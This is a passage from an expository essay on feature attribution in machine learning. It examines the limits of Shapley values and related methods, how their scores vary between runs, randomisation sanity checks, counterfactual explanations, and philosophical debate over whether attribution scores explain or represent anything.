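$$f_{+}(t) = t - 8\max(0, |t| - 0.5), \qquad f_{-}(t) = -t - 8\max(0, |t| - 0.5).$$

Within 0.5 of the case, $f_{+}$ rises and $f_{-}$ falls. Both return 0 at the case and have an average output of $-1$, so by completeness both scores must be 1. Replacing the 8 with 0 changes the score to 0, and replacing it with 80 changes the score to 10, though neither replacement changes anything near the case. This is because completeness makes the score depend on the average output, which depends on what the model does far from the case. The example extends to more features if $f$ ignores the others, which then score 0.

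Bilodeau and colleagues also consider very simple models that no adversary has chosen, which addresses the objection that nobody trains models like those above. These models have the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the case at $x = 1$. Take $n = 2$ and a background with mean 0 and mean square $m$ between 1/2 and 1. The slope at the case is positive when $a > 1/2$, but the score, $a(1-m) - 1$, is positive only when $a > 1/(1-m)$, which is more than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign for between 29% and 31% of the models.

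They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after increases than after decreases, and whether it varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost all of the tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but hardly any better than guessing on the images.

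The networks were small, and the comparison favours local methods because the questions were local. But people do use SHAP to answer local questions, and the theorem applies more easily to larger networks because they can represent more functions.

The theorem does not apply in some situations. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, they can recover its coefficients from the scores. If the change in a feature is small enough, the gradient shows how the output responds. Anyone who can run the model can also look for a change directly. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, the output never changes faster than the feature, and we want to detect an output change of 0.01 somewhere within the next 0.05 of the feature's range. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its present value over at least a fifth of that interval, so running the model at eleven random points in the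 interval will find a difference with probability above 91%. Checking features jointly takes more runs. For ten features and similar thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting more than 90% of such changes, with no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The theorem therefore matters most to people who receive scores without the model, such as a refused applicant or a regulator who has only a bank's report. Reading scores as claims about a model was attractive because $f$ is fully available, but these people don't have access to it.

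### Which feature drove the output?

A defender of Shapley values could accept all this and say that the scores answer a different question, namely how to divide the credit for an output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that they fail at this too. In one of their examples, two independent features each take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$:

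| Output of f | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. Létoffé and colleagues call a set of features *sufficient* if holding them at their current values guarantees the current output. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. Here the only such set is $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

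The Shapley values are the other way round. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only $x_1$ is fixed, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is fixed (the average of 1.5 and 1), and 1 when both are fixed. Feature $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is fixed second, so it scores 0. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so it scores 0.25. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree, and the earlier dispute over which to use does not affect this result. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous and differentiable functions with the same defect.

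One reply is that the scores measure what the value function defines. The prediction exceeds the average by 0.25, and the scores divide that excess among the features. Learning that $x_2 = 1$, with $x_1$ unknown, raises the expected output by 0.5, which is a reasonable ground for giving $x_2$ some credit. Relevance depends on what guarantees the output, not on averages, and a feature can shift the average a good deal without guaranteeing any output.

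Létoffé and colleagues partly agree, because they keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one that gives a set 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\{x_1\}$ and the pair are worth 1 and the other sets are worth 0, so the scores become $(1, 0)$. These scores agree with relevance because the new value function is built from the same notion of sufficiency. Létoffé and colleagues also define "misleading" as disagreement with relevance, so the example cannot show that the old value function is wrong for someone with a different idea of credit.

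The new scores also lose information. If we change the outputs in the top row of the table to 1.001 and 1,000,000, the scores are still $(1, 0)$. The scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish features that raise a prediction from those that lower it. Sufficiency also depends on every possible input, including combinations that no real person has, unless the analyst restricts the check to recorded cases.

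Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features under the two value functions on eleven datasets. The average overlap, where 1 means identical lists, ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on iris measurements to 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the decision trees, but the choice of value function clearly changed the list for most of the other models.

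The reply justifies the arithmetic, but not the way many people read the result. At $(1,1)$, changing $x_1$ moves the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing $x_2$ does nothing. Someone who took the scores $(0, 0.25)$ as advice on what to change would choose $x_2$ and see no effect. The question "Which feature drove this output?" can't be answered until the person asking specifies whether they mean a share of the distance from the average, a guarantee, or a change that would have altered the result.

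### How much the scores vary between runs

The scores discussed so far have been exact. In practice, software usually estimates them from samples of feature sets and background records, so even a claim about one fixed function has sampling error. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this error affects the short list of top features that people usually read.

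They used four main datasets: German Credit (988 applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people from the American Community Survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). On each they trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to a transformer for tabular data. To separate the sources of variation, they first kept the trained model and the case fixed while drawing new background records. In a separate test, they kept the explanation settings fixed while retraining the model. They ran each arrangement five times. The main experiments used 100 background records, a common choice in SHAP's tutorials, and up to 1,024 sets of features.

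For one German applicant, the transformer gave a 94% probability of bad credit. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan highest. Another run, with the same model and applicant, ranked three different features highest: savings, the checking account and credit history.

That applicant was an extreme case, but disagreement was common. When Hwang and colleagues compared the transformer's runs in pairs, the set of top three features differed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed across the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. The figure was 8.1% on German Credit and 11.4% on Diabetes. Feature rankings on Give Me Some Credit could also vary more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

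The scores changed much less than the rankings. Almost no pair of runs was further apart than the threshold that Hwang and colleagues use for numerical distance. The rankings probably changed more because many features had nearly equal scores, so small errors were enough to reorder them. But a distance below the threshold is weak evidence of stability, because the threshold is generous. It comes from a model in which two explanations each divide a fixed total among the features independently at random. With the settings they give, it works out at about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, where estimates from 100 random records were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training records.

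On Give Me Some Credit, using more background data reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three sets from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. Summarising the background by 100 cluster centres also made the runs agree with one another, but it moved them away from the scores based on the full data. For a decision tree, the top three differed noticeably from those full-data scores in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and in 6% with random records. The cluster centres define a different value function, so the runs agreed on scores for that function rather than for the one defined by the full data.

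For small problems, an auditor can remove the sampling error. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so the software can evaluate them all and fill in absent features from every training record. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain the predictions for 9,000 borrowers with 100 background records, or about ten seconds each. Using all 36,000 training records would take about an hour per borrower if the time grows in proportion to the number of records. That is too slow to do for every customer but reasonable for a disputed decision.

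Unlike resampling the background, retraining produces a different function, often an equally accurate one, and different scores can be correct for each model. Retraining generally changed the scores more than resampling did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A claim about the model that refused a particular applicant only has to be checked on that model. But a bank that says "our system relies mainly on savings" and retrains every month is making a claim about its training procedure, so it has to check the claim on several models.

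### Comparison with a randomised network

Exact calculation removes the sampling error, but some attribution methods have a worse problem: their scores hardly depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps (pictures of each pixel's attribution score) before and after. If the map barely changes, the method cannot help anyone understand what training did.

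*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation among the popular methods that failed the test. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. But the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for a random network.

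*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test. It found little similarity between maps before and after the model's weights were randomised, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't establish that much. A map that changes with the weights depends on the model in some way, but that dependence may not be what is needed to show what the model sees. Exact Shapley values of a network also change with its weights, and Bilodeau's theorem still applies to them.

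*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The proposal is to run the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, and to compute a statistic $T$ each time that measures how well the explanation fits. The p-value is

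$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \text{ at least as large as for the trained network}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper's experiments test probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Probes on the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. This result is a reason not to use chance as the baseline.

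For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions as $T$, but does not try it. In a linear model, such as the one in the earlier loan experiment, marginal scores equal the effects of resetting features to their averages, so the correlation is 1. But every randomised copy is also a linear model, with different coefficients, so its correlation is 1 too. The p-value is therefore 1, even though the scores match the effects exactly.

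The test would show whether the trained model is easier to explain than a random one, not whether the scores are true of the trained model. The correlation with interventions is already the evidence for that, without any random networks. Random networks are needed for claims about learning. If an auditor says that training taught a network to rely on a watermark, the watermark's score should be larger in that network than in networks with random weights.

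### What an auditor can report

For the German applicant with the predicted 94% risk, an auditor could report that the credit amount had a median score of 0.042 over five runs with 100 background records each, and that the scores ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. This is a claim about the model, and anyone with the model and the data can check it. An exact calculation with all the training records would give one number instead of a range, the credit amount's share of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

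If the exact marginal score is not 0, the auditor can add that the model uses the entry for credit amount. But they cannot conclude from the score that a smaller loan would have been approved. To find out, they should run the model on the same application with a smaller amount. If the applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, the auditor can search for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Bordt and colleagues cite such *counterfactual explanations* as an example of a method with a clear interpretation, because it is obvious which question they answer. Each explanation applies only to one application, and another applicant may need a different change.

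Scores are still useful to an auditor who can test a model directly, mainly because they help the auditor decide what to test. A model with 80 features has 3,160 pairs of features, and trying several values for each pair in thousands of cases takes a lot of computation. A large marginal score is a good reason to test a feature early, but a score of 0 doesn't justify skipping it. In both tables above, $x_1$ scores 0 at $(1,1)$, yet changing it alone changes the output.

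## Scores read as descriptions only

The score of 0 for $x_1$ in the two tables above was correct, but it was a mistake to interpret it as "$x_1$ has no effect". On the descriptive reading, every attribution score summarises a function, and any claim that goes beyond the number needs its own argument. Bordt and colleagues defend this view by comparing attribution methods with summary statistics.

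### Statistics of a function

A statistic reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, as the mean does with a list of incomes. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function in the same way. It is a rule $F$ that takes a function $f$, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the features and a data point $x$, and returns $k$ numbers:

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

An attribution method is what mathematicians call a functional, because one of its inputs is a function. In the running example, where $f(x) = 2x_1$ and the point is $(1,1)$, the marginal Shapley values are $(2, 0)$ and the conditional ones are $(1.2, 0.8)$. The gradient at that point is also $(2, 0)$. At $(3, 1)$ the gradient is still $(2, 0)$, but the marginal Shapley values are $(6, 0)$. Someone who sees only the pair $(2, 0)$ therefore can't tell whether it describes a gradient or a set of marginal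 Shapley values.

The definition is deliberately broad and also covers a model's error rate, measures of fairness and the nearest input that would receive a different label. A rule can satisfy it and still be useless, so it matters whether the statistic has an *interpretation*. Bordt and colleagues say a statistic has one if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. An error rate easily meets this standard, since a low one means the model will probably label a new case correctly.

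An intuitive concept, such as importance or trust, is one that people have before anyone writes down a formula for it. Because the concept is informal, nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures it, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to proof.

The *convergence argument* shows that different attempts to formalise a concept are equivalent. In the 1930s, mathematicians tried to define exactly what it means to calculate something by following rules. Alan Turing used an abstract machine, Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions, and others used equations that define functions step by step. All three approaches picked out the same functions. Because the approaches were so different, their agreement is good evidence that they had captured the informal idea.

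The *argument by derivation* starts from properties that any formalisation of the concept should have and proves that only one formalisation has them all. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox made such an argument about degrees of belief. He assumed that they are real numbers, that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A, and that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A. With some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

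### The argument from divergence

Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attribution is in the opposite situation to computability:

1. Attribution methods all address the question "Which features are important for the prediction?"
2. They give very different answers.
3. If they all formalised the same concept, they would agree.
4. So they do not all formalise the same concept, and the relationship between their scores and importance is unclear.

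The evidence for the second step is strong. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2024) also call the tools for explaining models inconsistent with one another, and propose necessity and sufficiency as the basis for a framework that would unify them. A shared vocabulary can make it easier to say how two methods differ, but it does not make their scores agree.

The last step doesn't follow from the premises. If ten methods disagree, one of them could still be the right account of importance, though no more than one. Turing's definition of computability would have been no worse if a rival definition had been wrong. Disagreement does remove a reason to trust any particular method, so defenders of a method have to argue for it in some other way.

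The first step is also doubtful, because disagreement between statistics is harmless if each measures something different. Bordt and colleagues cite the mean and the median as statistics that people know how to interpret. If five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $360,000, their mean income is $100,000 and their median income is $40,000. Both numbers are attempts to capture a typical income, and they are far apart, but each has a clear meaning. The mean is what each person would have if they shared their incomes equally, and the median is what the person in the middle earns.

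Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives reasons to expect many such questions. "Why did this applicant get this prediction?" is open-ended. It becomes narrower if the applicant asks why the model rejected the application instead of approving it, and narrower still if they ask which similar applications it would have approved. They could also ask why the bank uses this model, which a list of features would not answer. Two attribution methods therefore conflict only if people use them to answer the same question.

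Some attribution methods answer a clear question. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and the marginal value of a set, $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$, is the average output when we fix those inputs. It is harder to find a question that the Shapley value answers, because it averages over orders of arrival. In the first product example, each feature scored 1/2, yet adding a feature changed the output by either 1 or 0. The formula does give how much a feature adds on average when features arrive in random order, but an applicant's income and age don't arrive in any order, and it's hard to believe that anyone wanted to know this before they had the formula.

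The difficulty disappears for one class of models. If $f$ is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, the order makes no difference to the marginal score, which is

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)].$$

This is how much the feature's own term exceeds its average. Integrated Gradients gives the same number when averaged over reference inputs drawn from the same population, and so do conditional Shapley values if the features are independent. This small convergence result shows that the verdict of Bordt and colleagues is too sweeping, because whether a score has an interpretation depends on the class of models as well as the method. The result has limited practical use, though, because an analyst with a model of this form can simply plot each $g_i$.

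### Whether the axioms derive importance

Disagreement between attribution methods would matter much less if we could derive a single method from a set of requirements. Shapley's theorem has the right form, but its requirements apply to a value function that the analyst still has to choose, whereas Cox's apply directly to belief. Even after that choice, the argument works only if importance has to satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms.

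Symmetry and the null player axiom are plausible requirements, but efficiency is less so. It makes sense in Shapley's original problem because the players have earned a sum that someone has to pay out in full, whereas a prediction doesn't have to be divided among the features. If a safe needs two keys to open, each key is necessary, and calling each one half responsible is a convention.

If efficiency is dropped, other formulas satisfy the remaining three axioms. One is the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power and gives equal weight to every set of the other features. For a product of three features at $(1,1,1)$, with 0 again standing in for absent features, a feature adds 1 only if both of the others are present, which is true of one set in four. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, whereas each Shapley value is 1/3. With four or more features, the two formulas can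 rank the features differently. Anyone who prefers the Shapley ranking has to explain why importance must add up to a fixed total.

Linearity is also open to question, because it allows opposite effects to cancel. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, $x_1$ added 0.25 in one order and subtracted 0.25 in the other, so it scored 0. Averaging the sizes of these changes would give it 0.25 but would violate linearity. The cancellation is correct for dividing a total, but it is a defect for finding out whether $x_1$ matters.

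Shapley's theorem is therefore a good argument by derivation for the concept of dividing a total according to certain rules. Calling the resulting shares "importance" requires a further argument.

### The same problem in regression

Statisticians met this problem long before SHAP. In linear regression, $R^2$ is the proportion of the outcome's variance that the features account for. Dividing $R^2$ among correlated features is hard because the amount each one adds depends on which features are already in the regression. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging the amount each feature adds over all possible orders of adding the features. This average is the feature's Shapley value if $v(S)$ is the $R^2$ of a regression on the features in $S$. William Kruskal took up averaging over orders in 1987.

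Population A from the first section shows what statisticians disagreed about. The outcome there is $Y = 2X_1$ plus noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.8. If the noise has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 5 and the full regression has an $R^2$ of 0.80. These are four possible measures of each feature's importance:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared standardised coefficient | 0.80 | 0 |
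| R² of the feature alone | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Gain in R² when the feature comes last | 0.29 | 0 |
| Average gain over both orders | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If the features were uncorrelated, every row would be 0.80 and 0, so the convergence argument would work and "importance" would have a clear meaning. When features are correlated, the measures give different scores, and it is unclear whether the 0.26 in the last row is anything more than the average of 0.51 and 0.

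$X_2$ has a coefficient of 0, so its positive share can be seen as a product of the averaging. But $X_2$ could still influence $Y$ through $X_1$. If it does, raising $X_2$ by 1 would raise $Y$ by 1.6 on average, so it would be wrong to call $X_2$ unimportant. If $X_1$ influences $X_2$ instead, raising $X_2$ would not change $Y$, but the share would still be 0.26.

The sceptic has the better case. The two numbers behind the average are easy to interpret. One shows that $X_2$ predicts the outcome fairly well by itself, and the other shows that it adds nothing once we know $X_1$. Averaging them gives shares that add up to 0.80, but the average is harder to interpret than either number. An analyst can avoid this by reporting both. With many features there are too many orders to report every gain, but an analyst can still report two for each feature, the gain when it is added first and the gain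 when it is added last.

### Misread p-values and clear counterfactuals

People can misread a number even when it has a clear interpretation, and Bordt and colleagues use the p-value as a warning. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and their test detects 80% of the drugs that work. At a threshold of 0.05, they should expect 80 working drugs and 45 of the 900 useless ones to pass. The null hypothesis is then true for 36% of the drugs that pass, not 5%.

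If experts misread a statistic with a precise and well-known meaning, they will probably do worse with one whose meaning nobody has settled. Bordt and colleagues list some misreadings of attribution scores from the literature, such as the claim that a score of 0 for a protected characteristic shows that a classifier is fair. They add that papers showing how not to read these scores are much easier to find than papers showing how to read them.

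The contrast with p-values is a little overdrawn, because marginal Shapley values support at least one valid inference: if a feature's score is not 0, the model uses the feature. People commonly make the mistake of reversing this inference, believing that a score of 0 means the model ignores the feature. The misreading of p-values similarly confuses the probability of the data given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. A teacher can correct both errors by stating the valid inference. But the valid inference about Shapley values does not explain what their size means, and people use size to rank features.

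Bordt and colleagues also argue that benchmarks cannot provide the missing interpretation. Nobody would collect income distributions to find out whether the mean or the median explains them better. Their argument fits the experiments on marginal and conditional scores, in which each side treated its own version as the correct answer.

Counterfactual explanations have problems too. They give the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and the philosopher Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that which change is smallest depends on how we measure closeness, and that there is no principled way to choose a measure. Suppose a bank lends if an applicant's income in thousands plus five times their years in their current job is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand and two years in the job scores 50, so they could qualify with either 10 thousand more income or two more years.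 If we measure closeness by adding up the changes, the two years are the smaller change, because 2 is less than 10. But if the bank records income in tens of thousands, the extra income counts as 1 and becomes the smaller change.

Counterfactuals depend on the choice of distance somewhat as Shapley values depend on the choice of value function, but the dependence is less of a problem. Whichever distance the analyst uses, the result is a true statement about a change that would have reversed the decision, and anyone can check it by running the model. The distance only determines which of several true statements the applicant hears, whereas a different value function changes what a Shapley value means.

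Páez makes a stronger case when he says that a counterfactual shows people how to change an output but not why it changes. He cites a 2021 experiment in which people who saw only counterfactuals were no better at predicting a system's advice in new situations than people who saw no explanation.

### Whether a score is an explanation

People usually explain a decision by giving their reasons for it, and Bordt and colleagues suspect that the word "explanation" leads users to expect reasons from a score too. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that these methods do not show a model's reasons. But philosophers of science also accept many explanations that involve no reasons, such as the laws that account for an eclipse, and they disagree about whether the outputs of these methods count as explanations of this kind.

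Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that a scientific explanation has to be true, and argues that explanations of opaque models usually cannot be. He proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead, since a simplified model can help people understand something even if it is not strictly true. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls the term "explanation" misleading. Páez quotes her argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that was fully faithful to the model would be the model.

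Rudin's argument works against surrogate models, simpler models such as short decision trees that imitate $f$, but not against exact Shapley values, which don't imitate $f$. A score of 1.2 is no more a false copy of $2x_1$ than a mean income of 100 thousand is a false copy of five incomes. On the descriptive reading the score is true, but whether it explains anything remains open.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, list the philosopher Maya Krishnan and Páez among the critics who think that talk of explanation here is largely misguided. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, report her view that searching for definitions of such terms is a mistake, because it treats every problem with an opaque model as a lack of transparency when other solutions exist. For example, Bordt and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly with existing fairness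 statistics rather than inferring it from attribution scores.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are explainable on four standard accounts of scientific explanation. The oldest comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a network that classifies images, Erasmus and colleagues treat the weights and the way the network combines them as the laws, and the image's pixel values as the facts. The classification can be deduced from these. A larger network makes the deduction longer and harder to understand, but no less valid, so they conclude that complexity reduces understanding but not explainability.

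Páez replies that a list of one network's weights lacks the generality of a law, which is a fair point against this use of Hempel. He also claims that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings can fit the training data equally well. That is a problem for someone inferring the weights from the data, but an auditor with the model's file can read them and repeat the calculation. Neither side's argument settles the status of attribution scores, because Erasmus and colleagues defend the entire calculation as an explanation, and a list of scores leaves out nearly all of it.

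In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi offer a standard that a short summary could meet. They hold that a good causal explanation of a prediction correctly answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a wealthier applicant would have got the loan. They present SHAP and LIME as tools for checking whether a model has focused on something irrelevant. Their example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data.

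Shapley values do badly by this standard. The marginal calculation starts with the right kind of information, since each $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$ describes what happens when someone sets the inputs in $S$. But with 20 features, it reduces more than a million of these values to 20 scores. Bilodeau's impossibility theorem shows that, in general, we cannot tell from those scores even whether the output rises or falls with a feature.

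Páez credits attribution methods with more than the examples support. He writes that they show users which features are relevant to a prediction but not why. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, users cannot even tell from the scores $(0, 0.25)$ which feature would change the output. Páez's test of understanding is whether people can use what they have learned, for instance to predict what the model will do next. He cites a 2020 experiment in which saliency maps helped people very little in predicting how a network would classify new images.

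### The use of a description

The main objection to the descriptive reading is that there seems to be no point in computing scores if nobody may conclude anything from them.

One reply is that some conclusions need no interpretation. The model, the population, the case and the value function together determine an exact score. If a bank recalculates an applicant's exact score a month later, with the same entries and the same value function, and gets a different number, then either the model or the population has changed. This follows whatever the score means. (The reverse does not hold, since two different models can give the same score.)

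A more important reply is that scores can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Watson and Floridi imagine an algorithm that accurately predicts the subtypes of a poorly understood disease from molecular data. Attribution methods could then point to molecules that deserve further study. Boge and Mosig argue that the outputs of such methods can help scientists find explanations, provided the scientists make them testable and build them into a wider research programme. They do not claim that the outputs are typically explanations themselves.

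They describe an example of such a test from particle physics. Physicists wanted to know whether a network trained to separate signals from background events had learned certain physical quantities on its own. When researchers added those quantities to the training data, performance hardly improved. When others statistically removed the same information, performance collapsed. Both results support the hypothesis that the network used this information, and neither depends on what an attribution score means.

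A critic could object that even a random list of genes can suggest hypotheses, so the reply needs evidence that scores suggest better ones than chance would. In the gene simulation by Chen and colleagues, picking 40 of the 1,000 genes at random would find 1.6 of the 40 causal genes on average, and rankings by Shapley values did better than a random order. Benchmarks are useful here, even if they can't provide an interpretation, because they measure how often a ranking leads to something real. A good success rate justifies testing the top genes first, as long as the new problem resembles the ones in the benchmark.

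The test also has to be able to prove the hypothesis wrong. A biologist who checks a high-scoring gene by confirming that its activity correlates with drug response in the same patients largely repeats the information the model learned from. Silencing the gene in leukaemia cells before giving them the drug could show that the gene makes no difference to their response.

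## Scores read as evidence about the world: the argument and its premises

A biologist chooses one gene out of a thousand to silence because it has a high score. The experiment will supply the evidence, but by choosing the gene this way she is already treating its score as a sign of something in the leukaemia cells. Whether she is right depends on how the fitted model is connected to the patients. Freiesleben and colleagues argue in detail that such a connection can exist, and we can test most of their premises on examples.

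### From the best possible model to the fitted one

The argument starts from an ideal model and works towards the fitted one:

1. For a given loss, some function $m$ predicts the outcome with the smallest expected error. This *optimal predictor* depends only on how the outcome is distributed given the features, so it is a fact about the population.
2. Some questions about the population have answers that we could calculate from $m$, perhaps with added knowledge of how the features are distributed.
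3. The calculation is continuous: if we apply it to a function close to $m$, the answer is close to the right one.
4. The fitted model $f$ is close to $m$.
5. We can carry out the calculation for $f$ with the data we have, and estimate how far off the result may be.
6. Therefore the result for $f$ is an approximate answer to the question about the population.

With squared error, $m$ is the population regression function. Other losses have other targets, so the choice of loss limits what we can learn from the model. Suppose a lender trains a classifier only to maximize the number of correct labels. The optimal predictor is the more probable label, which is "repays" both for applicants with a 1% risk of default and for those with a 45% risk. We could not learn the size of the risk even from a perfect classifier of this kind. If the lender trains with a loss that compares probabilities, such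 as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the optimal predictor is the probability of default.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a question *identifiable* if it meets the second premise. This requirement is easy to overlook because it does not depend on how well the fitted model predicts.

### Why single weights represent nothing

Scientists traditionally learn from a model by looking at its parts. In the linear model of pupils' mathematics grades, the coefficient of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) stands for the strength of the association with the Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model *elementwise representational* if each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon.

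In the neural network that predicts the same grades, by contrast, a large weight can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. If the network is made of ReLU units, we can multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any prediction. The size of a weight in such a network therefore doesn't measure anything about the pupils.

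Like single weights, whole units may not stand for concepts. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a unit in an image network that responds to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars and bees. They also cite experiments in which altering a unit did not change the prediction as its supposed concept would suggest. There is little reason to expect a model's parts to match a science's concepts, because people build these models mostly without regard to the theory of the field that uses them, as Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*.

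The rescaling leaves the function from inputs to outputs unchanged, and only that function can be close to $m$. On this view, only the model as a whole can represent the population. This suits attribution methods such as Shapley values, which treat the model as a function and ignore its internals.

An auditor, who checks the model, and a scientist, who wants to learn from it, may run the same software on that function. The auditor may care how the model treats inputs that no real person has, but those inputs are a distraction for a scientist studying the population. The scientist also depends on the auditor, because it makes no sense to learn from a model until it has passed several rounds of checks.

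### Five steps, with school grades

Freiesleben and colleagues turn their argument into five steps and illustrate them with an imaginary researcher who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematical skills. She first makes the question exact by taking grades as stand-ins for the skills and asking for $E[Y \mid X_p]$, the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$.

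Next she has to show that the question is identifiable. Her network uses all the recorded features, so $m$ gives an average for each full combination of them and not for each Portuguese grade. But if she knew how the other features are distributed among pupils with the same Portuguese grade, she could average them out:

$$E[Y \mid X_p = x_p] = E\big[m(X) \mid X_p = x_p\big].$$

The third step is to turn this into a calculation that works for any function, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a *property descriptor*. Here the descriptor is the average of $f(X)$ among pupils whose Portuguese grade is $x_p$, which is the conditional value function for a set containing only the Portuguese grade. A conditional Shapley value is a weighted sum of such averages, so the argument extends to it, and Freiesleben and colleagues list it among the methods that can serve as property descriptors.

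In the fourth step she estimates the average from data. Few pupils share any one grade, so she adds six copies of the dataset, with every Portuguese grade moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She justifies this by arguing that grades are noisy, since pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. She then averages the network's predictions for all pupils, real or altered, with a given Portuguese grade. The result suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between 8 and 17.

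The fifth step is to state the uncertainty. The 95% intervals are narrow between 8 and 17 but wide outside that range, and very few pupils scored below 8. She therefore has good reason to believe that the relationship holds in the middle of the scale, but not to conclude that it is absent at the ends.

The altered copies are a weak point in the example because the estimate for a grade of 12 now includes pupils whose real grade was anywhere from 9 to 15, with their own study habits and family backgrounds. If these differ between weaker and stronger pupils, the estimate is no longer the average among pupils with a 12 and is somewhat closer to the marginal version.

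A simpler objection is that she didn't need a network, because she could have averaged the recorded mathematics grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that the example does not need machine learning, and they advise against using a model when a more direct method is more reliable. They see an advantage in using a model when features are easy to record but outcomes are not. For example, a hospital with scans of 100,000 patients but biopsies of only 2,000 could train a model on the 2,000 and then average its predictions over all 100,000.

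### Model error and estimation error

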